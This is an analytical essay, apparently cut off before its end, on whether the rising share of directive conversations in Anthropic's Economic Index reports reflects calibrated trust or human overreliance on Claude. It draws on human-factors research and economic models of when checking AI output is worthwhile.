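# Rising Directive Use of AI: Calibrated Trust or Overreliance?

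## What a directive conversation is, and how its share changed

In a directive conversation, a person gives an AI system a task and the system completes it with minimal back-and-forth. The term comes from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models. Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For most of these reports, it took about a million conversations from Claude.ai, its chat service for the general public, and sorted them by how the person and the model shared the work.

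In the first sample, from the turn of 2024 to 2025, 27% of conversations were directive. By August 2025 the share had risen to 39%, and by November it had fallen back to 32%. So people went through a period of delegating more, and then delegated somewhat less. (Delegation here means handing a whole task to an AI system, whether or not anyone checks the result afterwards.)

The rise has two obvious explanations. Claude's models improved during those months, so people may have sensibly handed over more. Or people may have got used to plausible answers and checked them less often than they should have. The difference matters because an error that nobody looks for can end up in a tax return or production code. The share alone fits both explanations, largely because of how Anthropic produces it.

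### Five types of conversation

Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, introduced the classification that later reports kept. It has five types, and their paper gives an example of each, on which the ones below draw:

- Directive: the person hands over a task and takes what comes back. Someone pastes in technical documentation and asks Claude to format it.
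- Feedback loop: the person hands over a task, tries the result, and returns with whatever happened. Someone asks Claude to fix a script that gives an error, then comes back with a different error.
- Task iteration: the person and Claude refine something together. Someone asks for a draft marketing strategy, likes it, and wants concrete metrics added.
- Learning: the person wants to understand something. Someone asks how neural networks work.
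- Validation: the person asks Claude to look over work they did themselves. Someone has written a database query and wants to know whether the logic is right.

Anthropic groups directive conversations and feedback loops as automation, and the other three types as augmentation. The distinction comes from labour economics, where automation means technology replaces human work and augmentation means technology complements it.

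Two of these names can be misleading. "Validation" means that the AI checks the person's work, not that the person checks the AI's. A feedback loop counts as automation, even though a user who reports an error message has evidently run the code, which is about the clearest evidence of checking that a chat log can offer. So whether a conversation is classed as automation or augmentation does not show whether the user checked the AI's work.

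A Claude model assigns the labels. Handa and colleagues told it to focus on how the person structures requests and engages with the assistant, to pick the most frequent pattern, and to answer "None" liberally when the conversation contains too little information. Human raters judged the label to be the best available one in 90.7% of 150 conversations. That is decent agreement, but the conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, and those users may not be typical.

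Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations involved writing or generating other content, and common requests included business emails and geometry problems. A directive request can be highly automated yet involve little decision-making by Claude. Anthropic later gave the example of translating a paragraph into French.

### The share from 2024 to 2026

| Sample | Directive | Automation (all) | Augmentation (all) |
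|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 27% | 41% | 56% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 49% | 47% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 45% | 52% |
| February 2026 | 32–33% (estimate) | 44% | 53% |

The automation and augmentation columns add up to a few points less than 100% because some conversations match none of the five types. Handa and colleagues reported 43% and 57% for the first sample, which add up to 100% and so seem to leave those conversations out. The 47% for August follows from Anthropic's later statement that augmentation rose five points to 52%. Augmentation was still ahead in another sample Anthropic took in February and March 2025. Automation led only in the August 2025 sample.

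For February 2026, Anthropic's March report, *Learning curves* (2026), plots the five types in a chart and describes the change in words as a slight rise in augmentation, with small increases in validation and learning. A wiki page summarising the report, Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), lists the automation and augmentation totals. It also gives the directive share as 38.1% for newer users and 29.4% for people who had signed up at least six months earlier. Both shares are percentages of labelled conversations only.

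These figures allow an estimate of the overall directive share. Directive conversations and feedback loops together make up 49.8% of newer users' labelled conversations and 41.5% of longer-standing users'. Across everyone the figure is 44 out of 97, or about 45.4%, so newer users must have supplied a little under half of the conversations. That mix puts the directive share at about 33.5% of labelled conversations, or 32 to 33% of all conversations. Rounding in the inputs could move this by half a point or so. Anthropic did not publish this estimate, but it suggests that the share barely changed between November and February.

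The series more or less stops there. In June 2026 Anthropic switched from seven-day samples to continuous sampling and began pooling ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, a product where Claude carries out longer tasks. The main text of the June report gives no new directive share for Claude.ai. It uses automation only as a characteristic of individual survey respondents, defined as the fraction of each person's sampled sessions that were directive or feedback loops. One of its examples of a feedback loop is a user who asks for an edit to an email and then wants it more casual, which looks rather like task iteration under the 2025 definitions. Anyone extending the series with the newer data will have to watch for this possible difference in classification.

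The rise in directive use has been tested better than the fall. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) reclassified the August conversations with the older model used for the previous sample and still found a significant increase in directive use, although total automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. They also found the shift across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks does not seem to explain it.

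The evidence for the decline is slightly weaker. Anthropic changed the classifying model again for November, and in its note on the change it mentioned no comparable rerun, saying only that such switches tend to have modest effects. But the switch that Appel and colleagues did test moved the automation share by four points, the same amount that automation fell between August and November. The drop in directive conversations was larger, at seven points, and Anthropic also found the move back towards augmentation across many occupations, so the decline is probably at least partly real, though its exact size is uncertain.

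Automation consists of directive conversations and feedback loops, in which people come back to report what went wrong. Subtracting the directive share from the automation share in the table shows that feedback loops must have fallen from about 14% of conversations to 10% in August, then risen to 13%. That fall is why automation gained only eight points by August while directive conversations gained twelve. Feedback loops may have fallen because less went wrong or because fewer people noticed.

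The series also covers only part of Claude use. The samples come from free and paid individual accounts and leave out business plans. Coding has also been moving from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, where hand-offs are far more common. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for a large share of API traffic. The directive share on Claude.ai could therefore fall while people delegated more to Claude overall.

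### Anthropic's explanations

In September 2025 Appel and colleagues tentatively offered two main explanations for the jump. The first was that the models had improved. If Claude anticipates what people need and gets it right on the first attempt, people have less reason to send a follow-up. The second was that people had gained confidence in handing over complete tasks as they used the product. Appel and colleagues added that the user base might also have changed. In support of the first explanation, they noted that tasks creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of usage while debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3%, a shift they thought might reflect more reliable models.

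They were less cautious in their summary, where they wrote that users were "entrusting Claude with more autonomy". They inferred an attitude from a pattern of messages, although the phrase is a natural way to describe the numbers. A directive request may grant very little autonomy, as the French translation example shows.

Then the share dropped. Anthropic (2026), in its January report *Economic primitives*, suggested that new product features might have drawn people back into working with Claude step by step. These features were file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise workflows. Most of the increase in augmentation came from task iteration, which is consistent with this explanation because someone who receives a generated file can then ask for changes to it, but Anthropic did not test the idea. Automation was still higher than a year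 earlier, so Anthropic took the underlying trend to be upward, but it revised its view of the earlier jump, writing that "the August spike overstated how quickly it was materializing".

Model quality alone does not easily explain the reversal. Claude's models did not get worse between August and November 2025, yet the directive share fell by seven points in those three months, a faster monthly rate than the twelve-point rise over the preceding eight. Something other than capability can evidently change the share quickly, perhaps product design, the season, or who was signing up. Each sample covers a single week, and Anthropic attributed part of a later drop in coursework conversations to school holidays.

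By March 2026 Anthropic had also backed away from the idea that heavy delegation is a sign of experience, because long-standing users were less directive than newcomers. This counts against learning-by-doing as an explanation of the August jump, at least the simple version in which people start out cautious and delegate more as they gain confidence.

### Calibrated trust or overreliance

Most of the vocabulary for the two readings, calibrated trust and overreliance, comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines such as autopilots and alarm systems. Several of these terms sound interchangeable in everyday speech.

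Trust is an attitude, how far someone expects the system to get things right, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. A person's reliance may not match their trust. A clerk with a deadline may send off a translation without much faith in it, and someone who trusts Claude a great deal may still reread every contract because the firm requires it.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task, so people check more carefully when the risk is higher. A person with calibrated trust might send a party invitation unread but check a dosage calculation line by line. Someone who redoes every sum by hand after the system has gotten a thousand right trusts it too little, which is also miscalibrated but less dangerous than trusting it too much.

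Overreliance means accepting AI output without checking it when the expected loss from an error outweighs the time and effort of checking. An unchecked answer is therefore not always overreliance, even if it turns out to be wrong. Skipping the check is reasonable when errors are rare and would do little harm, though it will occasionally go badly. A person can also overrely on AI for years without being harmed by an error.

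Automation bias and complacency can both lead to overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself, as when a paralegal accepts a model's list of relevant cases without ever opening the legal database. Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run of good results. An accountant who carefully checked the first ten generated spreadsheets but only glances at the fortieth may have become complacent, depending on how often the spreadsheets are wrong.

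On the calibrated-trust reading, people responded to better models roughly as they should. If first attempts succeed more often, fewer of them are worth checking closely, and a second message is often a waste of time. Growth in new code alongside a decline in debugging is what one would expect under this reading. The November drop is also consistent with it, since people who had experimented with handing over more would discover which tasks came back wrong and return to doing those jointly. The reading can hold even if users don't check most things, as long as the tasks they stopped checking were mostly ones where checking was no longer worthwhile.

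On the overreliance reading, people don't send a second message because they haven't noticed a problem. Noticing one takes effort and often knowledge. A language model's mistakes tend to be written as fluently as its correct answers, so a run of good results can lead people to stop checking well before the error rate justifies it. Fewer debugging conversations could then mean that people are finding fewer bugs. This reading is also consistent with the November data, because a user can move from directive use to task iteration by asking for three rounds of changes to a report's tone without verifying any of its figures.

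Each reading could be right about different people, or about the same person on different tasks. Neither may explain much of the shift if most of it came from new users with different habits and hardly anyone changed their own behaviour.

The directive share cannot show whether people's trust in AI is calibrated or excessive, because the label records how a person handed over a task, not whether anyone checked the result. Most checking would happen outside the chat, when people read an email before sending it, run code in their own software, or look up a claim elsewhere. Handa and colleagues said they could not observe any of this, including whether users fact-checked responses against other sources. They also noted that people might edit Claude's output after copying it out of the chat window, so some conversations that looked automated may have been more collaborative.

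Suppose, using some invented numbers, that in late 2024, 27 out of every 100 conversations were directive and people left the results of 9 of those unchecked. By August, 39 were directive. The number left unchecked could still have been 9, meaning people checked all 12 of the additional directive conversations, or it could have risen to 21, meaning they checked none of them. Anthropic would have reported 39% in both cases. Even 21 unchecked conversations would not establish overreliance without some idea of how often Claude was wrong on those tasks and how much harm a mistake would have done, since the additional 12 might all have been low-stakes tasks such as writing birthday poems.

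## When it pays to stop checking: theory

In theory, a short calculation can separate calibrated trust from overreliance by weighing the chance of an error and the harm it would do against the effort of checking.

### The checking rule

Let p be the probability that the output contains an error that matters. A check takes c in money or time and, if there is an error, catches it with probability d, the catch rate. An undetected error causes a loss of L.

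Someone who never checks expects to lose p × L per task. Someone who always checks pays c every time and still loses L whenever the check misses an error, which adds p × (1 − d) × L on average. Checking is cheaper when

c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

and this simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, c / (d × L). Above that rate a check is worth making, and below it the person does better to accept the occasional error. Overreliance can then be defined more exactly as skipping checks when the error rate is above break-even.

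Suppose a check costs $8 (ten minutes of someone's time at $48 an hour), catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets out costs $200. To keep things simple, fixing a caught error is free. The break-even rate is then 8 / (0.8 × 200), or 5%. Over 1,000 tasks the costs come out as follows:

| Error rate | Total cost, checking | Total cost, not checking | Errors that slip through, checking | Errors that slip through, not checking |
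|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12,000 | $20,000 | 20 | 100 |
| 7% | $10,800 | $14,000 | 14 | 70 |
| 5% | $10,000 | $10,000 | 10 | 50 |
| 3% | $9,200 | $6,000 | 6 | 30 |

At a 10% error rate, people should check. If the model improves and the rate falls to 3%, they should stop, because the checks would cost $8,000 and prevent only $4,800 of losses. But 30 errors then go uncaught, up from 20 when people were checking. So a rise in uncaught errors after people start delegating more is not by itself evidence of overreliance.

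If the rate has fallen only to 7%, stopping is a mistake because it costs $14,000 instead of $10,800. Stopping would then be overreliance, even though the model has improved.

Suppose both of these people are in Anthropic's data. One uses Claude for tasks where it errs 3% of the time, the other for tasks where it errs 7% of the time. Both hand over the task, take the result and leave, so each adds 1,000 directive conversations to the count. A chart of the directive share would look the same whichever of them is more typical.

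The break-even rate depends heavily on the stakes. With the same $8 check, it is 0.5% if an error costs $2,000 and 50% if an error costs $20. It also rises if caught errors are expensive to fix. With a repair cost of $40, a catch saves only $160 and the break-even rate goes up to 6.25%. So there is no single level of reliability at which everyone should start trusting Claude. A more reliable model is also not always worth a higher price. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), an economic model of AI services, includes a numerical example with some low-stakes and some high-stakes users. If fewer than about a quarter of users have high stakes, using a cheap model that hallucinates 20% of the time and checking more is better than paying extra for one that hallucinates 13% of the time.

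### How long to check

People can also check a little or a lot, which the simple rule does not account for. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error, the time needed to find it is random, with an average of k minutes, and the chance that the person has not yet found it falls exponentially with checking time. An error takes R minutes to repair if the person finds it and leads to a loss of L minutes if the person misses it.

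The person should keep reading as long as another minute of checking saves more than a minute later. After V minutes, the chance that the draft still has an undetected error is p × e^(−V/k). If it does, the next minute of reading has about a 1/k chance of finding the error, which would save L − R minutes. The person should therefore stop once the chance of a remaining error has fallen to k / (L − R), which is Lijo's version of the break-even rate. In the paper's example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find (k), ten minutes to repair (R) and 600 minutes to sort out if it escapes (L), so the break-even rate is about 0.85%.

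Someone who checks optimally lets errors through at that same 0.85% rate whenever the model's own error rate is higher. They read for about 12 minutes if the model is wrong 10% of the time and about four if it is wrong 2% of the time, but the finished work has the same error rate in both cases. A better model therefore saves them time, but it improves the finished work only once its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point they stop checking.

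In the table above, by contrast, uncaught errors jump from 10 to 50 when a person stops checking at the break-even rate, because the table treats a check as all or nothing. Real checks are probably between all-or-nothing and gradual, since there is often some fixed work (finding the contract, opening the database) before gradual reading can start. Lijo also had an AI model review drafts after telling it how often the drafter erred, and the reviewer switched between checking everything and checking nothing near the break-even point. That was a single model with the costs spelled out in its prompt, so it is weak evidence about people.

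Lijo's model also shows how much time misplaced trust wastes. On tasks where errors are common enough that people who believe they are ten times rarer still check a little, those people finish each task about 12 minutes sooner than well-calibrated colleagues. But once the consequences of their extra errors are included, they lose 33.5 minutes more per task than those colleagues. Anyone who measures only how quickly people finish their work will count overreliance as a productivity gain. Believing errors are ten times more common than they are wastes much less time, about seven minutes per task. So a person who is unsure how good the AI is should lean towards checking.

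### Why people may stop looking too soon

All this assumes people know roughly how often the AI is wrong and how good they are at noticing its errors. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, a review of research on when people choose automated over manual control, lists three ways such decisions go wrong. People may not realise they have a choice, may misjudge the value of the options, or may knowingly choose the worse one.

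Users could make the same mistakes when deciding whether to check an AI's answer. One user pastes in an answer without thinking to check it. Another guesses that errors occur 2% of the time when the true figure is 7%. A third knows the figures need checking but skips it because the workday is over. All three overrely on the AI, but only the second has miscalibrated trust.

Much of the classic theory comes from factories and cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it works properly. Bainbridge thought this was often impossible, because a person cannot follow a computer's decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough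 to run the process, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the results.

Bainbridge also cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Operators monitor a system poorly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Plants tried to keep operators alert by having them log readings, but people "can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

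The half-hour limit probably does not apply to someone reading a two-page memo, but the problem of the less capable supervisor does. Someone who asks Claude to write code with an unfamiliar library is poorly equipped to judge it, and may be able to check little except whether it looks right. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", and pointed out that a controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. An invented citation is just as hard to notice, because it has an author, a year and a journal like a real one.

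Bainbridge also expected people to gradually lose the ability to check. Knowledge that people rarely use becomes harder to recall, and they only build it up by doing the work and seeing the results. The first generation to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and can draw on those skills, but the next generation cannot. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so seldom practise.

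Parasuraman and Riley supplied much of the vocabulary that later researchers used in a 1997 paper. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. If a fault occurs once in a thousand cases and a detector wrongly goes off in 1% of the normal ones, it produces about ten false alarms for every real one, and operators may understandably start ignoring it. Abuse is a failure by designers and managers, who automate whatever they can and leave people with the remainder. It can lead to both misuse and disuse. A plausible modern case is an employer who hands out an AI tool and raises everyone's quota without allowing time for checks.

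*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. When the ship's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Besides calibration, the paper discusses resolution, which is how much a person's trust changes when the system's capability changes. It also discusses specificity, which is the extent to which trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system.

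Resolution matters for a general-purpose chatbot. If, in the example of the $8 check, Claude errs on 1% of a person's 500 emails and 9% of their 500 spreadsheets, the average error rate is 5%, which is exactly break-even. For someone who knows only that average, checking everything and checking nothing both cost $10,000. Someone who can tell the two kinds of task apart checks the spreadsheets and sends the emails unchecked, at a cost of $6,800. A person can therefore be right about Claude's average accuracy and still check the wrong things. For the same reason, an improvement in a model's average accuracy does not justify an equal increase in delegation on every task.

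Lee and See also reported evidence against inferring behaviour from attitudes. In an earlier experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire meant to measure complacency detected 53.4% of automation failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. They suggested, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people might be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explained both complacency and automation bias mainly through attention. They argued that complacency appears mainly when people have several things to do at once and attend to the manual tasks at the expense of the automated one. Automation bias has a similar source, and can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, sometimes evidence they have looked at without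 really taking in. Both affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not get rid of them.

On this account, a busy person ought to shift attention from a reliable system to less reliable things, up to a point, so complacency need not be laziness. Parasuraman and Manzey also described how the habit can reinforce itself. If someone gives a system less attention and nothing bad happens, they conclude that less attention was enough.

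A run of good results is weaker evidence than it feels. In the $200 example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below 5%. Under Lijo's method, a person needs 59 clean checks in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is that low if the checks catch every error, or 74 if they catch 80%. Many people would relax after ten. But if the true error rate is 7%, which is high enough that they should keep checking, there is a 56% chance that their first ten checks will find nothing, assuming the checks catch 80% of errors.

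A 95% confidence level is stricter than the rule requires. People also have other evidence, such as what colleagues say or how the previous model did, so someone who stops after 30 clean checks may be acting reasonably. The bigger problem is that someone who checks too little then gathers hardly any new evidence, whereas someone who checks too much keeps seeing that they could check less. A crash or an angry client reveals some of the missed errors, but the person who let them through never finds out about many others.

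As errors become rarer, each one probably also becomes harder to catch. Someone who finds a mistake in every tenth draft remembers what Claude's mistakes look like and expects another soon. If only one draft in 200 has a mistake, they may not have seen one for months, so they tend to assume a slightly odd sentence is correct. The remaining mistakes may also be subtler, if improvements to the model removed the obvious ones first.

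This complicates the checking rule, because the rule depends on the catch rate. If a person's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, their break-even rate doubles to 10%. With a 7% error rate, checking now costs $16,400 per 1,000 tasks, while not checking still costs $14,000. They are right not to check, but only because they have become worse at catching errors. When judging whether someone overrelies on AI, it seems better to use the catch rate they would have with ordinary care, since otherwise their own carelessness could justify not checking. If a user could not catch the errors even with care, a skipped check is not a good reason to call their behaviour overreliance. They may need a different checker, or may have to do without the AI on that task.

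### When someone else pays for the error

The calculation so far also uses a single number for L, even though the person deciding whether to check often doesn't bear the whole loss. For example, a consultant's client may act on the wrong figure, or a colleague may spend the weekend tracing a bug.

Suppose that $50 of the $200 loss falls on the user and $150 on other people. The user's own break-even error rate is 8 / (0.8 × 50), or 20%, while for everyone together it is still 5%. With an error rate of 7%, not checking 1,000 tasks costs the user $3,500 and checking them costs $8,700, so a self-interested user stops checking. That saves the user $5,200 and costs other people an extra $8,400. Even a user whose trust is well calibrated, and who knows the exact error rate, would make this choice.

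Delegation can also be rational for the individual user but excessive for society, which is a third possibility alongside calibrated trust and overreliance. Giving users better information about the model's accuracy would do little to reduce this kind of delegation, and might increase it if they had been overestimating the error rate.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The employee chooses the option that suits them best, and the institution gets the resulting quality. In the main model, employees have accurate beliefs and no biases, yet some become less valuable to the institution once they have AI.

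Huang and colleagues' illustrative parameters show how this happens. The employee succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the employee and 26 to the institution, which also bears 30% of the burden of the employee's effort. If an employee cannot check AI output and would spend 2 units of effort doing the task by hand, handing it over saves those 2 units but loses 1.4 through the lower success rate, leaving the employee 0.6 ahead. The institution loses 2.6 through the lower success rate and recovers only 0.6 as its share of the saved effort, so it ends up 2 units worse off.

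A better AI can lead more employees to delegate when this hurts the institution. A more efficient employee, whose effort takes only 1 unit off their payoff, does the task by hand when the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, it is still worse at the task than this employee, but the employee now delegates too, gaining 0.3 units while the institution loses 1. Huang and colleagues find a similar effect for checking ability, where a small improvement can lead someone to delegate before they can check well enough for the institution to benefit.

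These switches are abrupt in the model, where a tiny change in ability can take a person from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. If many of Claude's users were near such a threshold in 2025, a modest improvement in the models could have raised the directive share by several points without anyone becoming more trusting by temperament. But the abruptness is partly due to an assumption. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises steeply with the amount delegated, the switch becomes gradual, although the main pattern remains. The model is also static, so it doesn't specifically explain the fall in November.

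Huang and colleagues also apply the model to data on clinicians reading chest X-rays. One clinician working alone matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's output, the clinician matched them in 15 cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14. The researchers present this as an illustration of how to fit the model, not a test of it, and the two-case difference could easily be chance.

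Solving the problem by paying workers for accuracy becomes more and more expensive as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extending earlier work by Bastani and Cachon. If the AI errs 10% of the time and the $8 check catches 80% of errors, checking raises the chance of a correct result by eight percentage points, so the bonus for a correct result has to be at least $100 to make the check worthwhile for the worker. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,000, and the institution pays it on almost every task, mostly for work the AI got right by itself. Yin and colleagues show that more sophisticated payment schemes have the same problem if they depend only on accuracy.

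This matters less when stakes are modest. If an error costs $200 and the AI errs 1% of the time, nobody should check anyway, so the institution can drop the incentive. The problem is rare and very costly errors. If a wrong drug dose costs $200,000, an $8 check is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.005%, far below the rate at which accuracy bonuses become absurd.

Yin and colleagues propose that the institution make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay a bonus to workers who correct it. The reward for paying attention then depends on how often the institution plants errors, not on how often the AI makes its own. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea for control rooms, where designers suggested raising the number of signals to keep operators awake. She warned against making the computer itself fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. This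 objection is weaker if workers know about the scheme, as they do in Yin and colleagues' model. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, or workers will learn to spot only the planted ones.

Fines are another way to make users take other people's losses into account. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026), a paper on how companies should reward AI use, proves a version of an old economic result about taxing pollution. If the chance of an audit times the fine equals the damage an error does to others, the employee will choose the level of checking that is best overall. In the example above, with $150 of damage to others and an audit of one task in ten, the fine would be $1,500 per error. This assumes that the employee can pay the fine and doesn't mind risk, and few employers would find the second assumption realistic.

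The same gap exists between firms and the public. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which models an economy with highly capable AI agents, concludes that firms cut verification to the feasible minimum as their liability for failures approaches zero. The checking rule gives the same result when the firm's share of L is close to zero. But for a freelancer whose client notices every mistake, private and social losses may be nearly equal, so the gap must differ a lot between users.

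Some of the harm may come more slowly. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats a society's ability to scrutinise AI output as a public good, something everyone benefits from but nobody has enough reason to maintain. Each person who lets AI do their thinking loses some skill. They take account of their own loss but ignore the loss to other people, who also relied on someone being able to spot AI's errors. This extends Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators to a whole population.

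Private incentives can be enough in some conditions, though. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) models a population in which people can find things out for themselves, ask an AI trained on what others have written, or ask and then check. With only the first two options, people who ask free-ride on those who learn until asking is no better than learning, and the AI leaves the population no better off on average. If a correct answer is worth 1 and finding it oneself reduces the payoff by 0.3, the average payoff without checking is 0.7. It can rise to about 0.86 when people can also check and each check reduces the payoff by 0.1. People then keep checking out of self-interest, because it leaves them better off than learning from scratch. With learning at 0.3, this works only if a check reduces the payoff by less than 0.21, or about 70% as much as finding the answer oneself.

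## Chat logs: who delegates and what they question

If people's trust in Claude is well placed, they should delegate differently as they gain experience, and question its answers more when a mistake would be serious. Chat logs can be used to partly test both predictions.

### Long-standing users delegate less

The comparison of newer and long-standing users in Anthropic's *Learning curves* covers more than directive use. Business Data Solutions reproduces most of it, and OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, gives the success rates:

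| February 2026 | Newer users | Six months or more |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Conversations for work | 41.6% | 48.9% |
| Successful conversations | 66.7% | 73.1% |

The gap in success is 6.4 percentage points, or about 10% in relative terms. Anthropic ran regressions on individual conversations to see whether other differences between the groups explained the gap. With no controls, long-standing users were about 5 points more likely to succeed. Comparing people only within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a specific company, reduced the gap to about 3 points. Adding controls for the model, use case and country put it at about 4 points.

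The people who have used Claude longest delegate less and seem to get better results. Perhaps newcomers delegate too much, get poor results a few times and learn to stay involved. If so, some directive use is overreliance that people gradually correct with experience.

But newer and long-standing users also bring different tasks. The tasks most typical of newer users include writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party, while long-standing users are more often revising manuscripts or raising money for a startup. Simple requests like checking a score rarely need a follow-up. Anthropic controlled for the task when it compared success rates, but the 8.7-point gap in directive use is a raw difference, so some of it probably comes from the difference in tasks.

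Anthropic also acknowledged that early adopters are a self-selected group. Many may be programmers who worked step by step from their first day. The data also has survivorship bias because it omits people who signed up a year ago and then gave up. Suppose 100 people sign up and all use Claude equally often. Half make 50% of their conversations directive and half make 26% directive, for an average of 38%. If 40 of the heavy delegators leave within six months and everyone else stays, the average falls to 30% without anyone changing their habits. Comparing different people in a single week can't establish that practice improves results, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* presents the success gap as proof that it does.

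The success rate is based on Claude's own judgement of each conversation. Anthropic compared this measure with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of transcripts, and says only that it is directionally accurate. Claude sees only the chat, so it can easily count a wrong answer as a success if the user believed it. The measure may also favour experienced users simply because their chats contain more evidence of success. Someone who takes the first answer and leaves gives no sign that it worked, unlike someone who stays for three rounds and writes "that works, thanks".

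The tenure figures help show whether an influx of new users could have produced the jump in directive use in August 2025. About 40.6% of labelled conversations were directive that month. If every user had been a newcomer with February's habits, the share would have been only 38.1%. The share in the first sample, about 28%, was slightly below even that of long-standing users in February. A changing mix of old and new users therefore can't explain the full rise by itself, unless August's newcomers were more directive than February's. The two groups may have differed, since Anthropic noted that its Super Bowl advertisements brought in many first-time users around the February sample. Changes in the classifying model add some uncertainty.

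Delegation also varies by country and gender. Appel and colleagues found more automated use in countries with low Claude adoption, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. For its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 people's survey answers to their usage and found that women's automation share was 7.3 points lower than men's after controlling for occupation. Claude seems unlikely to be that much more reliable for men, so habit or attitude presumably explains some delegation, although men and women in the same occupation may still bring different tasks.

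### Better models and fewer bug reports

The shift from debugging to new code is easier to reconcile with calibrated trust, since code from more reliable models needs fewer repairs. The first sample had about four debugging conversations for every one that created code, and by August 2025 the ratio had fallen to about 1.5 to one. Computing tasks overall stayed at about 37% of use, so the change took place within coding.

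The breakdown by Appel and colleagues doesn't cleanly separate creation from debugging. They built their totals for each from occupational tasks whose share had changed by at least 0.2 percentage points. Of the 4.5-point increase in creation, 3.4 points came from a single task, "write new programs or modify existing programs", and modifying a program can easily mean fixing it. Some kinds of debugging also grew. For example, diagnosing and resolving hardware or software problems rose from 1.6% to 2.5%.

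According to Anthropic, modifying software to correct errors was still the most common task on Claude.ai in November, at 6% of conversations. Two versions of that task had together made up 6.5% in August, so its share had hardly fallen any further.

The directive share fell between August and November, even though Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in that period. The share then barely changed over the winter, when the improvement in models was larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Sonnet 4.5 could complete software tasks that take a person about two hours half the time. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released just after the November sample, was about five hours.

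Many chat users may not have noticed that improvement, though. In Anthropic's June report, only 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork used Opus models. The flat winter share is therefore weaker evidence against the better-models explanation than it seems, but that explanation still doesn't easily account for the fall in the autumn.

### Longer tasks fail more often

A user with calibrated trust should also know which tasks are likely to go wrong. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic estimated how long each task would take a person working alone and compared this with how often Claude succeeded. In API traffic, where 64% of requests were directive, success fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, passing 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly and, by extrapolation, would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

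Anthropic suggested that conversation explains the difference, because people break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way. If so, handing over a long task in one go lowers the chance of success. But people also choose what to bring to each product. Someone who has learned that Claude handles long spreadsheets badly may stop asking for them, which would raise the success rate and would be a form of calibration. The logs don't record the requests that people decided not to make.

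People don't seem to have delegated less when the tasks they brought were harder. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded on about 70% of requests that took less than a high-school education to understand and 66% of college-level ones. The automation share was essentially the same across education levels, and people gave Claude slightly more freedom to make decisions on complex tasks.

This looks only mildly like poor calibration. A rise in the failure rate from 30% to 34% increases the expected loss by about an eighth if nothing else changes, which would change few decisions about whether to check. These failure rates also differ from the error probability in the checking rule, because many failures are obvious to the user and an error that nobody noticed may count as a success. The harm from a mistake probably varies far more between tasks than Claude's success rate does.

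### Do people question more when more is at stake?

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) measured how often people question a chatbot's answers. They collected 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. They kept the 368,644 pairs in which the user was replying to something checkable. In 28.7% of these, the user visibly questioned the answer, either by asking for support ("What is your source?") or by disputing it.

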